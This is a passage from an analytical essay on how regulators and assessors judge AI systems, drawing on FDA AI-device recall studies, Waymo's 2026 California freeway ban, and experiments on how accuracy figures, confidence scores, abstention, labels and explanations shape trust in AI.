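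The margin shrinks quickly for minor crashes, which are common, but slowly for deaths. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so it takes them roughly 10 billion miles to cause 100. An assessor who counted only deaths would need a wide margin for many years, so she should also give weight to injuries and minor crashes.

Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents the related objection that the maker of a cancer drug can't excuse deaths during a trial by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway. This supports strict rules while nobody knows whether a self-driving car is safer, especially since other road users never agreed to take part in the trial, but it is a poor reason to ignore human crashes once the results are in.

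### Nobody to hold to account

A driver who kills someone may go to prison, and the fear of that makes people careful, but a car can't be deterred by punishment. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such threats only because they are tempted to misbehave, and a machine has no temptations. But the company that makes the machine does have temptations, as the claims about Cruise's crash video suggest.

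Accountability matters mainly because it affects how far a safety assessor can believe a carmaker. A favourable report is strong evidence that a car is acceptable if the company would face ruinous penalties for hiding bad results. With no penalty, the company could easily send the same report about a bad car, so the assessor should ask for independent tests before approving it.

This is a reason to ask for better evidence, not to require a safer car. It no longer applies once an identifiable company has to answer for crashes and for the truth of what it submits. Some people may still want to see a person punished, but fewer crashes wouldn't satisfy that wish.

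### Cheap improvement

Günther and Kasirzadeh's point that software is easier to change than a brain also applies to safety. If a cheap second sensor would prevent a third of a car's crashes, the manufacturer should fit it, even if the car is already safer than a person. Zerilli and colleagues similarly think a double standard would probably be justified if AI could become much more accurate and fair than people. The right requirement then depends on what further safety costs, and might be 1.2 or 20 times as safe as a person.

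Refusing approval to get improvements can lead to more deaths, however, because people go on driving in the meantime. Shariff and colleagues cite another RAND estimate, that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect, partly because the cars would improve faster with experience on the road. Shariff and colleagues warn that the gain could be much smaller if few people were willing to ride in the cars.

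Suppose human drivers injure 10 people a year in some town. A driverless fleet would injure 8, or 4 with software that is a year away. Waiting for the better software would mean two more injuries that year, with no benefit if the company would install it on time anyway. But if approval now would let the company delay the software by three years, waiting would prevent 12 injuries over those years. The argument for waiting no longer holds when further improvement gets expensive, or when it depends on experience the company can gain only after approval. A permit that expires unless the company installs the new software may be better than either waiting or approving the fleet unconditionally.

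The same reasoning can also support a higher safety standard for people. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* compares the problem to compulsory vaccination and argues that, under certain conditions, a state could justifiably ban the production and sale of human-driven cars.

### Telling a justified bar from a miscalibrated one

An assessor can use Hill's imaginary humans to test any extra demand she makes of a machine. She names the fact behind the demand, such as a short record, and asks whether she would demand as much of a person if the same were true of them. She also writes down in advance what evidence would make her reduce the demand, and by how much.

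Suppose a regulator requires a driverless car to measure five times as safe as human drivers because its record is short. A bus company whose drivers have equally short records should worry her just as much. If she would license the company without extra checks, the short record isn't her real reason. If she would treat the company the same way, she should be ready to cut the margin to about 1.2 once the car has driven far enough that human drivers would have had 100 crashes. If she keeps requiring five and can't point to another fact that supports it, her requirement is miscalibrated.

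The extra 11 points that Shariff's participants demanded of self-driving cars haven't been shown to fail this test. The participants may have trusted a safety figure less for a new technology than for a taxi driver. Shariff and colleagues didn't vary the amount of evidence behind the figure, but researchers could tell some people that the car's figure rests on a million miles of driving and others that it rests on ten billion, and see whether the gap closes for the second group.

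## What regulators' decisions show about strictness and leniency

Some regulators leave a public record of what they approve and restrict, which is more direct evidence of how they treat learned systems than surveys and experiments provide. The FDA has let more than a thousand AI medical devices onto the market, most with little clinical evidence, which looks lenient. California's DMV looks strict for barring Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways in November 2026, since the company reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. To judge either agency, we need to know what rule its officials were applying and what they knew.

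### Clearance by similarity

Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process. The manufacturer names a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new kinds of safety question. For software that reads scans, the evidence may be the software's results on old scans with known diagnoses. The FDA can ask for more evidence, but the process doesn't require a company to run a new study on patients.

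An official who reviews such a file decides whether the device is as good as an older one, and doesn't have to decide whether it makes patients healthier. The older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one, so small losses could add up. If each of ten successive programs were one percentage point worse at detecting tumours than the last, detection could fall from 90% to 80% without any official making an unusual decision.

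### What happened to the devices afterwards

In a recall, a company corrects or withdraws a faulty product, and for software the correction may be just an update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of these recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

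That 43% partly reflects how new the devices were. A device that the FDA cleared in early 2024 had been on sale for less than a year when the study ended, so any recall it had was early. The comparison figure comes from devices of 2008 to 2017, which had probably been on sale for longer. But first recalls were still concentrated in the first year when Lee and colleagues used a method that allows for short follow-up. They estimated that about 3.4% of devices have a first recall in their first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and less than 1% a year over the two after that. Longer testing before clearance might have caught some of those early faults.

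The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it, and the data are compatible with ratios from 1.6 to 4.7. If 4% of validated devices had a recall, a ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 10% of the others did.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) reports a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. Of 903 devices, companies had recalled 43, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range runs from 0.84 to 3.5 times. This result alone doesn't support the paper's conclusion that missing evidence goes with a higher chance of recall.

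The two studies are broadly compatible, because their ranges overlap and the statistical method that Ren and colleagues used is designed to pull uncertain effects towards zero. They cover mostly the same devices, though, so they aren't independent confirmations. A link between missing evidence and recalls is likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

In the newest study, Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues searched trial registries and journals for evidence of benefit from all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025 (HealthDay, 2026). They linked only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Just three devices had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths, illness or return visits to hospital.

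### Whether the FDA is too lenient

The FDA is too lenient if it clears devices that it should expect to do patients more harm than good, compared with care without them, and too strict if it refuses devices that would probably do more good than harm. However, the public record omits the devices it refuses.

The FDA's defenders can point out that companies never recalled about 94% of the devices. Suppose recalls identified every bad device, and a device without clinical validation had a 10% chance of being bad. By the threshold formula, clearing such a device would be a mistake only if the harm from a bad one were more than nine times the benefit from a good one. That seems unlikely for a program that highlights suspicious areas on a scan that a radiologist reads anyway, but it could easily be true of one that sets insulin doses.

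But recalls identify only the faults that someone notices. Imagine a program that detects 90% of cancers in the manufacturer's test but 80% in an ordinary hospital. A hospital with 50 such cancers a year would miss ten instead of five, and each would look like a cancer that doctors sometimes miss anyway, so nobody would have an obvious reason to report the program. A recall is also weak evidence that approval was a mistake, because a useful device may be recalled for only a small correction.

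The lack of outcome studies is therefore a bigger problem than the recalls. Without such studies, nobody knows how much good most of these devices do, so nobody can work out how much risk is worth accepting. Not every device needs a trial. A study large enough to detect a change in death rates would be excessive for a program that shortens a scan by two minutes. But three outcome studies among 1,357 devices is very few when some of them change who gets treated.

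These studies support the criticism that the FDA clears devices while knowing little about their benefits. They don't show that most of the devices are bad, or that officials trust AI too much. The 510(k) process requires just as little evidence from patient trials for many devices without AI. An official who insisted on a large trial from every AI company would be replacing Congress's standard with her own.

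### What Waymo's cars did

Waymo's cars began having trouble with freeway construction zones seven months before the ban. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, describes six incidents in April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

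Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, recalled 3,871 cars and finished updating their software on June 29. The update was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones and slow them down if they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures. It began letting passengers back onto freeways in Phoenix on July 29, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports.

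On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo said the recent construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

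The DMV imposed its restriction on Waymo on November 11. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the department had found an imminent hazard "due to recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", where workers and equipment are present. Groveman said that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and that the incident with the highway patrol had contributed to the decision. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

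Waymo kept its permission to drive on ordinary streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and voluntarily paused driverless freeway rides in other states. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts these restrictions with the company's impressive safety figures.

### What the safety figures cover

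By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, Waymo's cars would have had about 180 injury crashes over the whole distance, and human drivers about 1,020.

An outside study supports the general picture. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read descriptions of each crash involving a driverless car and judged whether an ordinary person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81% fewer injury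 crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's figures for human drivers and the study by Teoh and colleagues both leave out freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them in that period. This is a substantial gap, since freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

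Even a combined figure could hide a serious freeway problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of Waymo's miles were on freeways, where human drivers had one injury crash per million miles and Waymo had three. If Waymo's record on other roads stayed the same, it could still report 74% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers.

Critics raise two further doubts. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, a measure that depends much less on how many people are on board. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so the cars may now differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. This objection is stronger, though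 most updates probably improve the cars.

### Whether the freeway ban was an overreaction

The DMV would be too strict if it banned automated driving despite good reason to think it safer than the human driving it replaced, or kept the ban after Waymo had shown that the problem was gone. It would be too lenient if it knew about a defect in the cars and let them drive among road crews without good reason to think Waymo had fixed it.

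The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, made the general case against overreaction. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (July 2026), its chief executive argued that the standard should be "progress, not perfection". He wanted officials to judge the cars by data from millions of miles rather than by one viral video, at a time when human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year in the US. Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter.

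This argument is unconvincing because the DMV cited a fault that had come back after a software update meant to fix it. The argument would be convincing if the department had taken Waymo off every road because of the highway patrol video. By the Bayesian standard for errors, a repeat of the same failure is strong evidence that the repair was inadequate, and millions of miles on city streets do little to weaken that evidence.

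Counting every car separately overstates the evidence, however. The three cars on Route 101 met the same closure with the same software, so they are closer to one failure than to three. The seven cars in May also failed on a single day. But even if a regulator counts each day only once, the problem appeared on four days, two in April, one in May and one in November.

A lack of injuries isn't a good reason to wait either. A car that drives at speed through a construction zone without hitting anyone may have been lucky, and near misses let a regulator find the danger before a worker dies.

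Although the fault concerns construction zones, the DMV's ban on all freeways is easier to defend than a ban only on roads with planned closures. Waymo had already tried to steer its cars away from planned closures, and the incursions continued. If the car can't be trusted to recognise a closure when it reaches one, the narrower ban depends on a complete and current list of closures on the network.

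An unnecessary ban can also lead to injuries. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a ban Waymo would drive 5 million freeway miles a month in California, that human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, and that Waymo would have 80% fewer. Each month of an unnecessary ban would then cause four extra injury crashes if people drove all those miles instead. That may be acceptable for a month or two while engineers look for the fault, since one car hitting a road crew could do comparable harm, but it would be much harder to justify for two years.

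The best evidence for or against the ban would be a comparison of how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes per freeway mile. Human drivers also do this, sometimes drunk and at high speed. The DMV's public statement includes no such comparison, so we can't rule out that Waymo was already better than people even in construction zones. Still, on the available evidence, the restriction looks like a proportionate response to a specific defect. Whether it stays proportionate depends on what the DMV requires before lifting it. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway hazards". The last requirement is so vague that the DMV could use it to extend the ban indefinitely.

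Officials could also be called too lenient over the summer, when driverless cars returned to freeways with a repair that proved inadequate, but that criticism relies partly on hindsight. If a repair has an 80% chance of working, a sensible decision to accept it will still turn out badly one time in five. To judge the decision, we would need to know how many construction zones the updated cars had driven through before carrying passengers again, and how many they had handled correctly.

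### The law, outside pressure and psychology

An agency's decisions can look miscalibrated because its officials misjudge the systems, because the law sets the wrong standard, or because companies, politicians or the public push for a particular result. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, training officials to trust AI less would change little if the law requires them to clear any device that matches an older one.

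The influence of the law is the easiest to identify, because anyone can compare the rule with the decisions. The FDA's process doesn't require prospective trials, and they are rare across more than a thousand devices and many years. If reviewers' attitudes were the main cause, we would expect more variation, with sceptical reviewers demanding trials and trusting ones waiving them. Attitudes could still matter somewhat, because the FDA can ask for more data, but the rule alone explains most of the pattern. Lee and colleagues therefore propose changing the rule, for instance by letting a clearance lapse if the company doesn't supply confirming data.

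The law also helps to explain why Waymo's overall record didn't protect it. In draft rules, the California DMV (2025) asked manufacturers for evidence that a system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, and the November order was based on an "imminent hazard". Neither phrase makes the average human driver the standard, so a car that is much safer than human drivers overall can still be an imminent hazard to a road crew.

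Outside pressure is harder to detect. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recall events. After adjustment for validation, specialty and year of clearance, their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies also sell more units, so more people can discover a fault, and they may be better at reporting one. Even if investors do hurry companies, that doesn't show that anyone pressured the FDA. Abulibdeh and colleagues likewise blame financial incentives for the shortage of trials, but these incentives act mainly on the company that decides whether to pay for a trial.

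California's officials face pressure to be both lenient and strict. When the DMV issued its new rules in April 2026, it praised the state's lead in developing and adopting driverless cars, according to Sierra Daily News. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the industry's trade association welcomed the rules as a "clear, workable path". An agency that wants to keep an industry in the state has a reason to be lenient, while footage of a robotaxi evading police gives it a reason to look tough. Neither shows that pressure changed a decision. Companies can also influence decisions by lobbying for an easy legal standard, which officials then apply honestly.

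We can't tell from the records what part psychology played, but they are evidence against a general aversion to driverless cars at the DMV. In November 2025 the department widened the area where Waymo could operate, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, and a year later it restricted only the roads where the cars had repeatedly failed. Restricting only those roads is close to what Lee and See mean by specific trust, and it is much milder than what followed the Cruise crash and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. Teoh and colleagues observe that those two crashes were enough to shut down whole programmes.

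Officials may still have reacted too strongly to the highway patrol video. The DMV acted after a repeated failure, which justified a tougher response, but a dramatic clip was spreading at about the same time and could have led to a tougher response anyway. Since both came in the same week, nobody can use the public record to separate their effects. Internal documents might make this possible if they recorded what response officials were planning after the Route 101 incident, before they saw the clip.

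For medical devices, researchers could look for the effects of psychology by comparing reviewers who work under the same law. If the FDA assigned similar files to reviewers in rotation and recorded what each one demanded, consistent differences between reviewers could not come from the statute or, on average, from the devices. Researchers could also use the data to check whether devices cleared by the more demanding reviewers failed less often, or whether those reviewers only cleared fewer devices.

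## Which ways of presenting evidence improve calibration

A chart, label or explanation that a company adds to its file may help an assessor tell good systems from bad ones, or it may only make her more or less willing to approve systems of either kind. If she approves fewer systems after seeing it, she isn't necessarily judging them better.

### How to test a practice

Better decisions don't prove that people have become better at judging an AI. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. People who follow it on a random 70% of questions will get 62% right (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If a reassuring badge makes them follow it on 90%, they will get 74% right, although they are no better at spotting its mistakes. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, the same badge would lower their score from 46% to 42%. In *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*,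 Schoeffer et al. make the general point that "blindly" following an AI more often can raise accuracy without any improvement in discernment.

People can follow an AI about as often as it is right and still judge poorly when to trust it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it equally often. They get everything right if they overrule it exactly when it is wrong, but only a third right if they overrule it only when it is right.

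*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) describes two clearer signs of over-reliance. One is that people accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. The other is that wrong suggestions spoil decisions that would have been right more often than correct suggestions fix decisions that would have been wrong. To check for the second sign, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the AI. The loan experiment in He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, allows this check because He and colleagues recorded each decision before and after the AI's advice.

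A practice passes the test if it increases d′, which measures the gap between how often people accept what is good and how often they accept what is bad. Most experiments test whether people can tell a single AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which matters to an assessor who uses AI output as evidence. An official who licenses systems has to tell a good AI from a bad one, and only an experiment with several AIs can test that.

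A practice that only shifts assessors' threshold for trusting a system can still help those who were too strict or too lenient, but it will change their trust in dangerous systems as much as in safe ones.

### Accuracy figures

An assessor often has a figure from the manufacturer and a few results of her own, and how she should combine them depends on whether they come from the same conditions. Suppose a scan-reading program was right on 90 of 100 scans in its maker's test, and then on 6 of 10 in her test at a hospital. If the two sets of scans are alike, she can pool them, and her estimate falls only to 87% (96 of 110). But a program that is right 90% of the time would get six or fewer out of ten only about 1% of the time. The hospital's scans are probably harder, in which case the maker's figure is a poor guide to the program's accuracy there. The ten hospital scans alone give an estimate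 of 60%, but they are compatible with anything from 26% to 88%, so she needs to test more scans from the hospital.

People seem to give more weight to what they see a system do than to what they read about it. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) cites earlier work in which telling people a system was accurate increased their reliance on it up to a point, but watching it make correct recommendations increased their reliance more. Giving more weight to observation is sensible when people see many typical examples, but it is a weakness when a company chooses the examples, or even just the order in which they are shown.

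Telling people how accurate an AI is can still change their behaviour when they have already seen many of its results. In the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, some participants saw only the AI's predictions, while others also read that it was correct 80% of the time. Everyone learned after each of 50 decisions whether they had been right, so they could have worked out the AI's accuracy without being told. Reading the figure raised the odds of following a correct prediction by 32% and the odds of following a wrong one by 33%. The increase for wrong predictions could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that people became more selective. Participants who read the figure got 79.6% of decisions right, compared with 79.0% for those who hadn't.

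This poor result for the most common way of describing an AI's performance is unsurprising, because nobody can tell from an overall accuracy of 80% which fifth of the predictions are wrong. Overall accuracy is better suited to comparing systems, or to deciding whether to use one at all.

### What a headline figure hides

A single figure can mislead even when it is used only to compare systems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model tried every question six times, and the researchers used those tries to calculate two scores: how often a single try is right, and how often a model would get a whole group right in 16 tries, four at each variant.

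The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points when they had to be right every time (63.0% against 92.4%).

Part of that widening is arithmetic, since small error rates add up over 16 tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, its 97.8% would give a consistency score of only about 70%. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on the same few questions. The consistency score reveals this clustering, which affects how an assessor should test. A single test of a question will catch an error the model always makes, but it has a five-in-six chance of missing one that occurs on one try in six. Across the 18 models, the shortfall in consistency came about equally from questions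 a model always failed and questions it sometimes failed.

An overall score also averages over very different tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% for consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions and 69.9% on questions about images. An assessor deciding whether to let the model read pressure gauges in a factory should look only at the image score.

However, the consistency score could make an assessor too strict if she doesn't see the same figure for people. Kelly and colleagues asked four people to answer one question from each group. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions (63%), whereas GPT-6.2 Astra would get four out of four on 97.5% of all the questions. The comparison is rough, because four people differ from one another more than four tries by one model do. The researchers had also selected questions that some model had failed and most people had answered correctly.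 Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to read 86% as "less reliable than a person".

Consistency scores should improve people's judgement, because they contain information about reliability that a single-try score leaves out. This is untested, however, because Kelly and colleagues studied models and not the people who read the models' scores.

### Confidence in each case

A figure for each answer might show which answers are wrong, which one overall figure can't do. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, two more groups saw such figures. One saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and the other saw how accurate the AI had been for similar individuals, which was meant to convey its strengths and weaknesses. In both groups, the odds of following a correct prediction were about twice as high as among people who saw only the predictions. The groups got 82.5% and 81.5% of decisions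 right, respectively, slightly more than the AI would have alone.

When the AI was wrong, a low extra figure reduced the odds that people followed its prediction by 39% in the confidence group and 45% in the other group. A misleadingly high figure raised the odds to 2.8 and 1.9 times the level among people who saw only the predictions. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a misleading figure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out across all the errors. The improvement came from people accepting more correct predictions.

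The benefit would have been larger if fewer of the figures had been misleading, and the figures could have done harm if more had been. An AI's confidence scores may well be too high in conditions unlike those it was trained on, which is when an assessor most needs a warning. She should check that the scores are calibrated in the conditions of use before she relies on them.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that describing strengths and weaknesses calibrated trust slightly better than showing confidence scores. The differences between the two groups weren't statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either method.

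### Systems that sometimes decline to answer

An AI can also show uncertainty by withholding advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The AI gave one group advice on every decision and withheld it from another group on two. Instructions had told the second group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help. The study then measured how many people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

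Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% accepted advice from the AI that sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38.2% for the AI that always spoke. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% for the selective AI and 73.4% for the constant one, a difference that could be due to chance. The silences seem to have kept self-rated experts paying attention to the advice. When their first answer was wrong, their acceptance of constant advice fell from 57% to 41% during the experiment, while their acceptance of selective advice held steady.

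Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because self-rated experts found the selective AI less tiring. But in their analysis, effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect needs another explanation.

The result shows a change in how much people trusted the AI. It doesn't show whether they got better at telling good advice from bad, because the AI's advice was always sound. The AI also withheld advice at random, so its silences gave no information about the quality of the remaining advice. Experts accepted more advice from the AI that sometimes withheld it, even though it was no better than the other one. A company could get the same effect by making its product withhold advice now and then. Regulators and auditors probably rate their own expertise highly, so this may work on them.

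Real abstention should be more useful, because a system that declines hard cases is right more often on the rest. It can also make the system look better than it is. Suppose a program would get 900 of 1,000 cases right. If it declines 200 difficult cases, 60 of which it would have got wrong, it gets 760 of the remaining 800 right. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, although its answers to those 800 cases are the same as before. An assessor therefore needs to know how many cases the program declined and who will handle them.

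### Labels for systems with hidden defects

Sometimes a file omits the most important fact, such as whether the test data resembled the conditions of use. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied how much an incomplete label helps then. Of these experiments, it is the closest to a regulator's task, because people had to tell good AIs from bad ones.

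The 330 online participants judged images of skin, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each of 30 decisions, they could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten AIs, and they earned money for every correct answer. Three, six or nine of the ten AIs were "lemons", the economists' word for products with hidden defects, and were wrong far more often than right. Some participants saw only the AIs' names. Others also saw each AI's accuracy score, which was high for every good AI and for one in three lemons.

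The last column of the table is a calculation of how someone would do by picking at random among the AIs with high scores:

| Lemons among the ten AIs | Delegations to a lemon, names only | Delegations to a lemon, accuracy shown | Random pick among high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

The accuracy scores helped people avoid bad systems but had no significant effect on how often they delegated. This is close to the ideal result for a way of presenting evidence.

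The scores helped much less when lemons were common. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the label became harder to use, or that the more capable participants had stopped delegating. The last column suggests a simpler explanation. With nine lemons, three of the four AIs with high scores were lemons, so even someone who read the label carefully would usually have picked a lemon. Regulators who see mostly weak products therefore need a better test more than they need a clearer label.

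In one case, with six lemons, people should have delegated more once they had the label, but they didn't. Delegating at random lost them money compared with answering for themselves, whereas delegating by the label gained them money.

Another 30 people faced nine lemons and one good AI, and saw the quality of each AI's training data, which was enough to identify the good one. They rarely delegated to a lemon (7.7% of the time). But they delegated only 57.7% of decisions to the good AI, even though it was right 90% of the time and people in earlier studies were right 50–60% of the time on such tasks. They were excellent at telling good from bad but set too strict a threshold for delegating. If officials behave the same way, complete disclosure will help them find the good systems, but they will still be too reluctant to approve them.

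### Explanations

An explanation may not help an assessor see when a system has gone wrong, though people often hope it will. The best evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how the model weighed each feature, and others saw only its prediction. Both groups saw the same predictions for nearly every apartment.

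A model for pricing apartments added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure on the screen stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't see how the model worked, even though seeing the figure should have made them more likely to notice the problem.

Seeing the model's workings helped people predict its output, at least when it used only two features. But it didn't make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the simple, transparent model than in the complex, opaque one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. That difference disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with lower prices. These experiments show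 that transparency can make errors harder to spot, but not that it increases trust.

Transparency probably did harm by giving people too much information. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and the harm essentially disappeared. People with the transparent model also corrected its errors better when they had made their own estimates first. A short list of the cases that differ most from the test data may help an assessor more than a full account of how the system works.

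Those explanations were accurate, but a company can also choose one that hides a fault. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a program for bail decisions that used race and gender, then produced a description of it that left out both and cited acceptable factors instead, such as whether someone had been in jail before. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the program when shown this description as when shown its real rules.

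Explanations are usually judged by fidelity, the share of cases in which they give the same answer as the system, but Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. This can happen when a factor the system is forbidden to use is closely correlated with permitted ones. For example, a lending program might reject everyone born abroad. If everyone born abroad in the test data has a credit history shorter than five years, and nobody else does, then the explanation "it rejects people with short credit histories" matches every decision. Assessors can detect this by testing a case that separates the two factors, such as an applicant born abroad with ten years of credit history.

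This experiment is more worrying for regulators than the one with apartments, because the participants were experts in the relevant field and judged a whole system from a description, much as an official does. They looked carefully for the factors that should have worried them, but the description had left those out.

More recent work mostly finds that explanations affect how much people rely on an AI more than how well they judge it. The literature review in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) finds that explanations can increase reliance on language models and that expressing uncertainty can reduce it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved puzzles with an AI's help. Those who read explanations from a language model agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered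 from 16.2% of its wrong ones, compared with 75.8% and 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probabilities.

Neither group was significantly more accurate overall. At those rates, people shown explanations would do better than people shown probabilities if the AI were right more than about 72% of the time, and worse if it were right less often. An assessor doesn't yet know how often her AI is right, and a wrong approval may do far more harm than a wrong refusal, so she has more use for probabilities, which better help people recover from the AI's errors.

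Explanations have some uses. A detailed report made auditors treat an AI and a human specialist alike, though it didn't make them stricter. Engineers also need to know how a system works to fix it. But it is a mistake to treat an explanation as evidence that the system is safe.

### The limits of presentation

How a person approaches the evidence may matter more than its format. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they weren't just objecting to everything. But the study didn't randomly assign these attitudes, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

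Beck and colleagues randomly assigned whether people had to supply the right figure when they rejected a wrong one. People who had to supply it accepted more wrong figures. An official form that requires a written reason for every objection, but not for agreeing, could have the same effect.

In the opinion article *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), Marai, Baaden and colleagues point out that researchers developed visual explanations of AI largely to increase trust rather than to calibrate it, because they assumed users would be reluctant. They describe clinicians who trusted a medical prediction tool unconditionally, even when its developers knew that some of its predictions were wrong. The tool could explain each prediction by showing similar past patients. The people who had helped build it liked this feature, but wider audiences didn't use it.

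Most of the evidence on presentation comes from people with little at stake. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described the components of pay, 41 mentioned no bonus for good performance. Participants in the first apartment experiments received a flat $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for spotting the absurd price of the three-bathroom apartment. An assessor has stronger reasons to look closely, but also has a much longer file to review.

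| Practice | Effect on level of trust | Effect on discrimination | Strength of evidence | Who was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall accuracy figure for one AI | Up | None found | Weak: one small experiment, plus earlier work on the level of trust | Online participants |
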